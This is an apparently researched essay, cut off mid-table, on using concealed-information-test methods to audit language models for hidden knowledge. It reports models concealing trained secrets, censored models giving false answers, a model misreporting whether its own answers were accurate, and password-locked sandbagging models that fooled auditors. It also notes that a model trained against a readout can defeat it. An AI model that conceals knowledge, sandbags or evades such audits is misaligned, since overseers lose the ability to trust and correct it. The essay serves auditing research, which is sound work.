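Getting the model to complete a text worked almost perfectly for the instruction and the gender, and much better than any internal method. It mostly failed for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results. Outside auditors may not be able to use these methods, because standard access doesn't usually let customers make a model write the user's side of a conversation.

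The internal methods did much better on the secret word when the user simply asked the model for a hint. The auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hint alone, and about 85% of the time with the logit lens or either of the other two methods that supplied words. This makes sense because a model has to use the word to give a hint about it, but can refuse a direct question without using it.

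A recognition test might avoid this difficulty by showing the model "gold" among other words. The models are public, so this would be easy to try.

### Guesses without a false-alarm rate

All these figures describe models that had a secret. The closest thing to an innocent examinee was a control in which the researchers extracted the same kinds of information from the original model, before it learned any secret. When the auditor received this information together with a hint from a secret-word model, its accuracy fell from 42% to between 9% and 30%, because the irrelevant words led it to ignore good hints.

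In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested this "oracle" on the same models. When asked directly for the secret word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For the secret instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong and usually gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

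An oracle that names a word even when a model hides none would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, five of which hide a word, and the oracle names a word for each of the 100. If it is right about 21% of the hidden words, only about one of the 100 names will be correct. Other methods also force a guess. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used 20 of the secret-word models, and one of its comparison methods required a small language model to reduce a list of feature descriptions to a single English word.

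Researchers have since found clearer traces of secret words. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) grouped similar activations into regions and looked for regions that existed in a secret-word model but not in the original. In 19 of 21 models, some of the new regions corresponded to words related to the secret. This is encouraging, but the connection is easier to see when you already know the secret.

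*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to measuring false alarms. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in words and checks the description by trying to reconstruct the activations from it. The study used twelve secret-word models built on four base models and counted how often a description named the model's own secret word or another model's. On one base model, one description in 5,531 named another model's word.

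The other models' words served as decoys. If an auditor has a short list of candidates and the descriptions keep naming one of them, this is strong evidence that it is the hidden word. But the figure doesn't measure how often the descriptions name a word that no model is hiding, which an auditor without a list needs to know.

It may be easier to detect that a model has a secret than to identify the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) searched descriptions of activation differences for vocabulary about secrets and guessing games, such as "clue" and "reveal". Such vocabulary appeared for every secret-word model built on Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B, though the signal was weaker for the smaller Gemma 3 12B. An auditor who found these words would know that the model was playing a game, but not which word it was hiding.

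Finding nothing is also hard to interpret, because the tool that reads the activations may have missed the secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used secret-word models to study how a fine-tuned oracle can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

### How realistic the secrets are

Researchers can easily make a secret too obvious. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. The secret-word models' activations were so biased towards the secret that internal methods worked unrealistically well. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material to the training data.

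The amount of other training matters for later methods too. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its original on ordinary web text and counts which words the fine-tuning has made more likely. The method requires access to the original model, but it uses only the two models' raw scores for each possible next word. On models with deliberately planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases without any questions aimed at them. It also found relevant words more reliably than an older method when the researchers diluted the fine-tuning with unrelated text.

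Even the improved secret-word models learned their secret in one short round of training. A secret learned over long, varied training might be more spread out in a model's activations. The censored models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* are more realistic in this respect.

### Making a list from the model's own answers

A searching test can't find a city that isn't on its list. Open elicitation needs no list, but it gives the auditor a guess without a known error rate. An auditor could use elicitation to propose candidates and a recognition test to choose among them. Dingeto does something similar for quiz questions by taking the candidates from the model's own answers.

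To find a secret word, the auditor could list candidates from many hints, the logit lens and texts the model completes. The list should also include words that fit the hints even if the model never produces them, because training may have suppressed the secret word. For example, if the hints mention wedding rings and Olympic victories, "gold" is an obvious candidate.

A list made this way is biased. If the model often mentions the moon for reasons unrelated to any secret, "moon" will get onto the list, and the model may respond to it more strongly than to the other words. The auditor should therefore run the same list on a comparison model, ideally the original model before fine-tuning, and look for the word whose score differs most between the two models.

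The list also shouldn't be too long. Suppose the readout scores the right word 2 standard deviations above the average for wrong ones. With four wrong words on the list, the highest will score about 1 standard deviation above that average, so the right word will usually come first. With 1,000, the highest will score about 3.2 standard deviations above it, and a wrong word will usually come first.

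Once one candidate leads, the auditor can test it on a fresh set of questions, with the other candidates as decoys. This turns the searching test into an ordinary one, because the auditor has chosen the critical item in advance. The fresh questions should remove a lead that arose only by chance, but they will not remove a lasting preference that the model has for a word, so the auditor still needs the comparison model.

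The auditor may also have to try several kinds of question. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people. The models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. A yes-or-no test could therefore have missed this knowledge even though the models weren't hiding it.

It is less clear how to give a model the option "another city". A suspect who knows the woman is in a city not on the list can recognize that this option is true, but a readout fitted on specific answers might not respond to such a general phrase as it does to those. The auditor would first have to check this with questions where the model knows the right answer but the list leaves it out.

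### Why copies of a model are not a group of suspects

Breska and colleagues' approach of pooling responses across people probably would not work with ten copies of one model. This is an inference from how language models work, not a published finding. Pooling helps with people because their private associations differ. One suspect has a sister in City C and another used to live in City D, so these associations largely cancel out, while the shared secret does not. Ten copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same associations. If the model responds to City C for an irrelevant reason, all ten copies will too, and averaging will not cancel out that response.

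The effect is easy to calculate. If each examinee's irrelevant responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two examinees is *c*, the standard deviation of the average over *n* examinees is

√(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

Averaging over ten unrelated suspects (*c* = 0) reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.32, while averaging over ten identical copies (*c* = 1) leaves it at 1. Models fine-tuned from the same original would fall in between. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging over ten of them reduces the standard deviation only to 0.91, and averaging over a thousand reduces it only to 0.89.

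Models from different developers would be more like separate suspects, although they often learn from much of the same text. An auditor could use them to look for a fact that all of them might have learned, but not for a secret that only one company's models contain. In that case, the auditor can ask one model many different questions that all have the secret as their answer, and add up the scores for each candidate answer. This averages out the quirks of individual questions, and the comparison model helps to remove any that remain.

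## Does recognition prove that the model is hiding something?

Recognition does not prove that a model is hiding something, even when the model gives a wrong answer. Language models often fail to produce facts that an auditor can find in their activations, including facts that nobody trained them to hide. The evidence for concealment is much stronger if the model answers correctly after the auditor removes whatever made it answer wrongly. Even then, the model may have been playing a role or repeating a trained response, without trying to deceive anyone.

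### Innocent people who know the details

The same problem arises with people, since recognition shows knowledge and not guilt. An informed innocent, such as a shop assistant who heard about the stolen ring from a detective, may respond to "ring" much as the thief does.

Ben-Shakhar reviews experiments by Bradley and colleagues that included "informed innocents", who knew details of the mock crime but hadn't committed it. They generally responded more strongly to the critical items than people who knew nothing, but the researchers could still tell them from the guilty participants. Two later studies, one of them by Nahari and Ben-Shakhar, found no difference between informed innocents and guilty participants when the test came straight after the mock crime. When the test came later, the informed innocents responded less strongly because they had forgotten more of the details.

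A delay therefore gives innocent people some protection, and most real suspects take the test well after the crime. A delay can't help with a language model, because its weights stay the same until someone trains it again. A model that learned a fact from a harmless source will recognize it just as well a year later.

Researchers have also tried rewording the questions. In the guilty actions test, the examiner asks "Did you take a ring?" instead of "Did the thief take a ring?" A shop assistant who has heard about the ring can truthfully answer no, while the thief has to lie. In one experiment this significantly reduced false alarms among informed innocents, but the test still flagged 50% of them. A later experiment found no benefit, and neither wording separated informed innocents from the guilty. This is less surprising because skin conductance depends little on whether people are trying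 to hide what they know.

Ben-Shakhar concludes that examiners should not use the test on details that have leaked. Nobody knows how often leaks happen. He takes the low false-alarm rates in the two Israeli field studies as a sign that the details had stayed secret in those cases.

Japan's Supreme Court accepted polygraph results as evidence in 1968, but courts discuss only a few such cases a year. According to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, legal writers think a positive result can carry considerable weight if only the culprit could have known the detail, but the judge treats it as one piece of evidence among others. Investigators use a positive result mainly as a reason to find out how the suspect knows the detail.

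Japanese courts usually consider whether recognition has an innocent explanation, such as a leak, a private worry or a guess. Similarly, a model may have read the fact in a harmless document, may favour a word for unrelated reasons, or may have worked out the answer from the question and its options. These explanations cover where the recognition came from, but with a model, the auditor also has to ask whether the failure to give the right answer is concealment.

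The police procedure makes this second question easier to answer for people. The examiner drops every detail that a suspect admits knowing, so a shop assistant who mentions what the detective told her is never asked about the ring. Anyone who is asked has just claimed not to know the answer. People can normally say what they remember if they want to, but a language model sometimes can't.

### Models that know more than they say

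*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between what models recognize and what they output. The study tested three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on ordinary facts that nobody had trained them to conceal.

Their definition of knowledge works much like a recognition test. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is

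*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from an activation probe. Comparing the values of *K* from these two sources shows whether the activations contain more knowledge than the outputs.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers list two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, including "BMW". Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Gemma was more likely to produce the correct answer than the wrong one in three of them, so *K* was 0.375. When the researchers asked Gemma whether each answer was true and used its probability of saying so, it ranked five pairs correctly. The activation probe ranked all eight correctly. Yet Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%,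 and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the output-based score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

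For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The probe may have responded partly to differences in style, because the added answers came from a database while the model had written the wrong ones. But when the probe could choose only among the model's own answers, it still picked a correct one 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer. Some of the gap therefore seems to be real, although the study covered only fairly small models.

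A model can recognize the right answer and still give a wrong one without hiding anything. Dingeto's concealment detector looks for much the same pattern, a wrong answer when another option scores higher. The gap between how often a model recognizes the right answer and how often it gives it varies so much between models that an auditor can't rely on a normal value measured in another model. The auditor should measure the gap in the suspected model, using equally obscure questions about subjects it has no reason to conceal.

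### Removing the pressure to conceal

To infer concealment, an auditor needs evidence that the model recognizes the right answer, gives a contrary answer, and changes its answer when the pressure to conceal is gone. The pressure could come from an instruction in the prompt, a role the model has to play, or training. A refusal is not a contrary answer, because a model that says it won't discuss the theft isn't pretending to know nothing about it.

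The table shows the results one would expect in five situations. The auditor measures recognition while the pressure is still present.

| Situation | Recognizes the right option | Answer under pressure | Answer without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recognizes the answer but can't produce it | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Conceals the answer | Yes | Wrong | Right |
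| Plays a character who gives a false answer | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Accepts a false claim in the prompt | No | Wrong | Right |

Removing the pressure to deny knowledge distinguishes concealment from the failures in *Inside-Out*, which occurred without such pressure. Testing recognition distinguishes concealment from cases where the prompt has changed what the model treats as true. However, role-play gives the same results as concealment on all three measures.

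The auditor's method of removing the pressure must not supply the answer or make the model better at answering questions in general. The auditor can check for general improvement by making the same change for neutral questions of similar difficulty. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of right answers about a censored protest from 30% to 80%, but only from 70% to 73% on other historical events. General improvement then explains very little of the change. If both shares had risen by 30 points or more, the prompt might just have improved the model's answers on every topic.

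### What censored models know

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* applies the third requirement to two models that the Chinese developer Alibaba trained for public use, the 32-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They asked the larger Qwen model each question five times and kept the 100 it answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. Their scoring rated a refusal above a false claim, so the selection favoured questions that produced false claims. The results therefore don't show how often Qwen makes false claims about these topics in general.

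The researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, each question 20 times to find out what a full answer should contain. They extracted the factual claims, checked them with a third model and kept those that appeared at least three times, which left more than 1,500 facts. They then asked the Qwen models each question ten times and counted a fact as stated if the answers gave it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

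Without any special treatment, the larger model stated 69% of the facts and contradicted 22%. The simplest evidence that it has the knowledge is that it sometimes gives correct information about topics on which it often makes false claims. The smaller model stated only 26% of the facts, so it is less clear that it has the knowledge. The next table shows how these figures changed when the researchers tried to weaken the censorship.

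| Method | 32B: stated | 32B: contradicted | 8B: stated | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 69% | 22% | 26% | 44% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76% | 20% | 27% | 42% |
| Earlier questions with truthful answers in the prompt | 86% | 8% | 50% | 38% |
| Training on honesty in other subjects | 77% | 17% | 73% | 20% |
| Continuing a plain text | 85% | 8% | 61% | 22% |

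The last method does not use the chatbot format. The model receives a document in which a censored Chinese AI evades a question, followed by a note that an unbiased AI would answer differently. The model then has to write the unbiased answer.

None of these methods gave the models information about the censored topics. Training on other subjects raised the smaller model's share of stated facts from 26% to 73%, so most of those facts must already have been in the model. The same approach worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 stated 26% of the facts normally, 87% when continuing a plain text, and 92% after 16 earlier questions with truthful answers.

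But some of the facts would be easy to guess. For example, a model that has to write what an unbiased AI would say about a clash between police and passengers in Hong Kong could guess, without remembering the event, that videos of it spread on social media. Other facts, such as the year the founder of Falun Gong left China, are much harder to guess. Asking the same kinds of questions about invented events would show how much guessing contributes.

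The methods may make a model more truthful without making honesty its goal. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat also made the larger model more truthful, and so did training on ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers suspect that such changes weaken the censorship, perhaps because the developer trained the model to censor mostly in short conversations. The cause hardly matters to an auditor, because the change in the answers still suggests that the model had the knowledge.

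A method that works on a model built for an experiment may fail on one that a company has censored. Earlier researchers, including Cywiński and colleagues, got models to reveal secrets by having them write the user's side of the conversation. With the Qwen models, this method revealed fewer facts than simply asking. The smaller model usually stopped too soon, and the larger one went on to write a reply that was still censored.

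### Asking the model whether its answer was true

The study also tested ways of detecting false answers. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Method | 32B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 92% | 96% |
| The model judges it as another model's answer | 86% | 83% |
| The model says whether its own last answer was inaccurate | 75% | 34% |
| Activation probe | 71% | 83% |

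Both Qwen models were good at identifying their own false answers when the prompt presented these as another model's work. This framing is an easy way to remove some of the pressure, because the model no longer has to answer the sensitive question itself. The models' success suggests that they had information that contradicted their answers.

Asking the smaller model directly about its last answer gave worse results than guessing. It reported an inaccuracy after 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. The second figure has a standard error of about 9 points, but the contrast with the other method is large. The model can evidently judge a claim fairly well and still give a misleading report about its own answer.

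The researchers take the probe results as further evidence that the censored models represent which of their statements are true. They trained each probe on unrelated statements by comparing activations when the prompt asked for accurate information with activations when it asked for inaccurate information. But in earlier checks, the probes barely distinguished right from wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, with AUCs of 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one. In the main test, the larger model's probe also flagged 43% of truthful answers. The changes in the models' answers are better evidence of what they know.

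### Does a contrary answer count as a lie?

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. An honest mistake is not a lie under this definition, because the model believes what it says.

In one test for lying, researchers compare what a model believes with what it says under pressure, for example when it has to write publicity for someone who would benefit from a false claim. To measure belief, they ask the model about a fact several times without giving it a reason to lie. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief and do not count a lie. Otherwise, they count a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief.

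The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a follow-up question designed to take it out of its role. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or dishonest. This supports the labels, though a model might also call its statement a lie because the follow-up question prompted it to reinterpret what it had said in its role.

The benchmark can miss concealment that comes from training. A neutral question about the Tiananmen protests still gets a censored answer, because the model censors the topic in every ordinary conversation. If the model gave the same censored answer every time, the benchmark would record that answer as its belief and find no lie. A recognition test could help by showing that the model's activations favour a different answer.

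The definition also requires intent, which Ren and colleagues build into their scenarios but don't measure. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this requirement makes clear examples of deception by current models very hard to find. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

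Smith and colleagues give an example from the benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a story. The benchmark would count this as a lie, but the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. Most of the models that Smith and colleagues asked found such prompts much less realistic than prompts from actual users. Being asked may have made the models suspicious, so this doesn't prove that they saw the scenario as fiction when they first answered.

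In another case, the prompt seemed to change what the model believed. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise, but after the benchmark's role-play prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A model that calls itself Qwen because it believes the prompt is mistaken, but it isn't hiding anything.

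A model can even give a wrong answer on purpose and be open about it. In an experiment with Gemma 3 27B, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A recognition test would probably find the right answer in its activations, and Gemma might well give that answer if the user didn't mention a weapon. An auditor who read only the letter would infer concealment, but the explanation after it rules that out.

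Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from a conditioned response. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without knowing that whining makes its owner think it needs the toilet. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears may likewise just be producing the response that its training rewarded. The same may be true of Qwen's answers about Tiananmen. There is strong evidence that Qwen conceals facts, in the sense that it has them and answers as if it did not. But the experiments on censorship weren't designed to test whether it is trying to make users believe something false.

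To test whether a model is trying to mislead, an auditor could tell it that the user already has proof of the theft, or that nobody will read its answer, and see whether its denials change in a way that would make sense for someone trying to mislead. Denials that stay the same would suggest habit. An auditor can also compare the model's denials with its actions. If it denies having read a file but uses details from it during a task, it has access to the information it denies having, though it may have been trained to deny this.

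### When a model can't report what it knows

"I don't know what the thief took" is a claim about the model's own knowledge, which the model may have no reliable way to check. Smith and colleagues note that models trained to refuse certain requests sometimes deny abilities they clearly have in other contexts, and that it is unclear whether the models are aware of them. Such a denial could be false without being a lie, because the model might have learned to give it regardless of what it knows.

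The results for the smaller Qwen model fit this explanation, since it judged claims much better than it reported on its own answers. They also fit the explanation that it learned in training to defend those answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

An auditor can reduce the problem by asking about the facts themselves, such as what the thief took, rather than whether the model knows them. If the model recognizes the ring as the stolen item, the answer "The thief took a watch" contradicts that recognition directly, whereas "I don't know" contradicts it only if the model can tell what it knows. The auditor can also measure how often the model normally denies things it knows. Suppose it can answer detailed questions about 200 small towns that nobody has trained it to conceal, but says it has never heard of 40 of them. It then wrongly denies knowing 20% of the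 towns. If it also denies knowing about 20% of the accident reports whose contents it recognizes, poor self-knowledge could explain all of those denials. If it denies knowing about 90% of them, something about the reports is causing the extra denials, and concealment becomes a much more likely explanation.

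## What does it mean when no recognition shows?

A test result that shows no recognition is weaker evidence than one that does. A person may have forgotten the detail or used countermeasures, and a language model may hold the knowledge in a form that the readout can't detect. A negative result is informative only if the examiner can show that the test would have detected the knowledge had it been present.

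A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. In the laboratory, the test detects about 80% of people who know the critical items and flags about 5% of those who don't. A positive result is therefore 16 times as likely from someone who knows the items as from someone who doesn't, while a negative result is less than 5 times as likely from someone who doesn't know them (95% against 20%). In the Israeli field study that missed 42% of guilty suspects, a negative result was only 2.3 times as likely from someone who didn't know. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 50% chance that a suspect knows what the thief took. With that study's error rates, a positive result would raise the chance to 97%, but a negative one would lower it only to 30%.

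### Forgetting

In most laboratory experiments, participants memorize the details of a mock crime and take the test straight afterwards. Ben-Shakhar describes three studies in which researchers waited one or two weeks before testing. By then participants had forgotten some of the critical items and no longer responded to them. They mostly forgot peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, and could still respond strongly to central ones, such as the type of weapon.

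Forgetting can ruin a test that asks about the wrong details. In a test of six questions with five options each, a hit might be a strongest response to the critical item, with four hits needed to catch a thief. If a thief remembers all six details and has a 75% chance of a hit on each question, the test will catch him 83% of the time. If he has forgotten three of the details and responds to those questions at random, it will catch him only 25% of the time.

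Stress during the crime may help preserve memory of the central details. In another experiment that Ben-Shakhar describes, researchers varied how stressful the mock crime was. Among participants under high stress, delaying the test seemed to make little difference to how well it worked on central details. Real crimes are usually more stressful than mock ones, so this result is mildly encouraging for police use.

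A weak response doesn't prove that someone has forgotten. Gamer and Berti gave their participants a multiple-choice memory test after the recordings, which showed that they remembered the peripheral details that had produced weaker skin responses. Police examiners can't check memory this way, because a suspect who denies knowing what the thief took will deny it on a memory test too.

### Countermeasures

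Countermeasures work best when they strengthen the responses to decoys. In the earlier example, skin conductance averaged 0.8 units for the ring and 0.5 for the four decoys, which gave a d of 0.6. If the thief bites his tongue to raise his responses to two of the decoys to 0.8, the decoys will average 0.65 and d will fall to 0.3. If he does this for all four, d will fall to zero.

He can also use a mental countermeasure, such as recalling an exciting memory, which the examiner can't see. Ben-Shakhar cites two studies in which mental countermeasures significantly reduced detection by skin conductance but had no effect on detection by respiration. Elaad and Zvi (2019) review these and several other studies in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*. Skin conductance was usually the most vulnerable of the traditional measures, and blinks and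 eye movements were even more vulnerable. Physical countermeasures generally reduced detection more than mental ones. But in the modern studies Elaad and Zvi review, guilty participants who used countermeasures still responded more strongly to the critical items than people who knew nothing.

One likely reason respiration holds up better is that an exciting memory makes people sweat more, just as recognition does, but recognition also makes their breathing shallower. Klein Selle and colleagues found that this change in breathing seems to come from the effort to hide something. A thief who thinks of something exciting when he hears the decoys is still making that effort when he hears "ring".

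In most of these experiments, researchers told participants which decoys to manipulate, but real suspects have to work that out for themselves. Elaad and Zvi let 120 students playing murderers decide how often to answer "yes" to a decoy, falsely confirming that it was part of the crime. These answers were the countermeasure, so the researchers could count every attempt. Students who considered themselves good liars or scored higher on narcissism used it more often. The evidence was mixed on whether frequent use changed their responses to the critical items.

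Countermeasures can also weaken brain measures. In one imaging study that Ben-Shakhar cites, detection fell from 100% to 33% when participants used them. The P300 was also vulnerable in the original version of the test, which uses targets as the reaction-time test does. Pressing a finger or wiggling a toe at certain decoys makes those decoys significant too, so they produce a larger P300.

J. Peter Rosenfeld's laboratory developed the complex trial protocol to counter this. It splits each trial into two parts. The participant first sees either the critical item or a decoy and presses the same key either way to confirm having seen it. About a second later, a target or a non-target appears, and the participant decides which it is. In the original protocol, the targets competed with the critical item for attention and weakened the response to it. Separating the two tasks removes this competition.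 It also gives participants more to do, which may be why they find it harder to use countermeasures at the same time.

For each experiment, the table shows how many participants the test detected among those who had the knowledge. Knappe and colleagues collected the figures. The groups had only 11 to 16 people each.

| Experiment | Protocol | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
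| Mock crime, 2004 | Original | 82% | 18% |
| Mock crime, 2008 | Original | 47% | 11–27% |
| Personal details, 2010 | Complex | 100% | 100% |
| Mock crime, 2011 | Complex | 83% | 100% |
| Personal details, 2012 | Complex | 100% | 71–92% |
| Personal details, 2016 | Complex | 93% | 80–88% |

In the 2012 experiment, detection fell further as participants used countermeasures on more of the decoys. The complex protocol therefore reduces the effect of countermeasures but does not eliminate it.

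Knappe and colleagues also estimated the effect across all 54 entries in their analysis. For mock crimes, their model predicts that countermeasures reduce d from 1.30 to 0.25, which is close to guessing, with the original protocol. With the complex protocol, it predicts a d of about 1.3 with or without countermeasures. The estimate for the original protocol is uncertain because only five entries combined that protocol with countermeasures, and three of those came from the same study. The analysis also lists the first session of the 2004 experiment under the complex protocol, which is probably a coding error because Rosenfeld's group didn't introduce that protocol until 2008. One entry is unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

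Ben-Shakhar wrote in 2012 that other laboratories needed to replicate Rosenfeld's results. The 2016 experiment by Lukács, Weiss and colleagues found that the protocol kept most of its accuracy. But all these participants were volunteers instructed in the laboratory, and a suspect with months to practise might be better at hiding recognition.

### Why a model's activations may show nothing

A result that shows no recognition is at least as hard to interpret for a language model as for a person, even though a model doesn't forget facts over two weeks and can't distort the test by pressing its toes against the floor. The model may never have learned the fact, or a developer may have removed it. The model may also have stored the fact somewhere the readout doesn't measure, or have learned to hide it.

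An activation probe can only detect what the model computes while it processes a particular prompt, which may be much less than its weights contain. If the prompt doesn't cause the model to retrieve what it learned about the theft, its activations won't distinguish the ring from the watch, however good the probe is. The auditor may also have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong kind of question. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' models could name facts about invented people that they couldn't confirm when asked yes-or-no questions.

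Concealment is the most troublesome explanation because a model trained against an internal readout can defeat it, as Dingeto acknowledges. A result that shows no recognition is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge if its developer had both a reason to hide that knowledge and access to the readout during training.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers are most tempted to accept a finding of no recognition after unlearning, because they have tried to remove the knowledge and want it gone. In two of the models that Dingeto tested, recognition fell almost to the unknown-item baseline. But Dingeto doesn't claim that the weights have lost the information, and accepts that light retraining can bring some of it back.

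Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer had trained a model on that fact and then made it unlearn the year. If unlearning really removes the year, the final weights should be no different from those of a model that learned and unlearned 1948, apart from the randomness of training. In mathematical terms,

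*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the right answer, *θ* is the model's weights before unlearning and *U*(*θ*) is the weights afterwards. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means nobody could learn anything about the answer by studying the weights.

Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model's weights still contain a piece of knowledge, so Deeb and Roger tried to recover it. They made models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, then retrained the models on four fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any large improvement on the remaining facts had to come from information still in the weights.

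They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts the models had learned in their original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, including RMU, which Dingeto also tested. Retraining still worked even when RMU had been applied strongly enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge. The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge survived even after allowing for them. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one recovers to 53%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained only 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

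The results were different when the researchers taught models the birth years of invented people and then made the models unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached up to 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have left little to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently added facts are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. They tried only one such set of facts, but the result suggests that experiments with invented facts can overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from a model's original training.

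They also checked whether retraining could find knowledge they were sure the model still had. They taught a model invented birth years for a set of people by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they trained only the second half to make it answer wrongly about some of the people. Its accuracy on those people fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned the answers were unchanged. Retraining on some of the hidden birth years raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

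More recent work reports the same weakness. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which forgotten knowledge returned after retraining on related text. It also cites a study in which quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, sometimes restored the erased knowledge. A developer could therefore confirm that a model had forgotten something, then accidentally undo the unlearning by quantizing the model for release. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the limitations of existing unlearning methods as fundamental.

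The choice of retraining material matters, because retraining a model on what it was supposed to forget can simply teach it again. The useful comparison is then with a model that never saw the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on the forgotten material, and those that had been through standard unlearning quickly recovered it. Models unlearned with a new method recovered it more slowly, but they still resisted retraining less than a model that had never seen it, which suggests that the new method also leaves some trace of the material.

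A readout that shows no recognition after unlearning is therefore evidence that the model no longer uses the knowledge in the usual way. Whether that is enough depends on who will have the weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so knowledge that returns after light retraining is still a risk. If a company keeps the weights to itself, making the knowledge hard to reach may be enough. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle, but warn that developers tend to overestimate how hard the knowledge is to reach.

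### An audit in which silence misled the auditors

Taylor and colleagues describe a sandbagging exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organization FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. The exercise shows how a null result can mislead careful people. The auditors judged five models and could compare each with a weaker one that they knew to be harmless.

Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model that looked much larger because it had extra layers that did nothing.

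In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours and could not train the models. They read the models' answers and tried many prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any improved performance. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weak model, and prompting improved its scores less than it improved those of some harmless models. The auditors concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. They were at least 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging.

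The table summarizes how the main methods performed, including some results from after the exercise.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers | Missed Cedar, found Oak somewhat suspicious | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Missed Cedar, improved Oak by 8 points | Often improved just as much |
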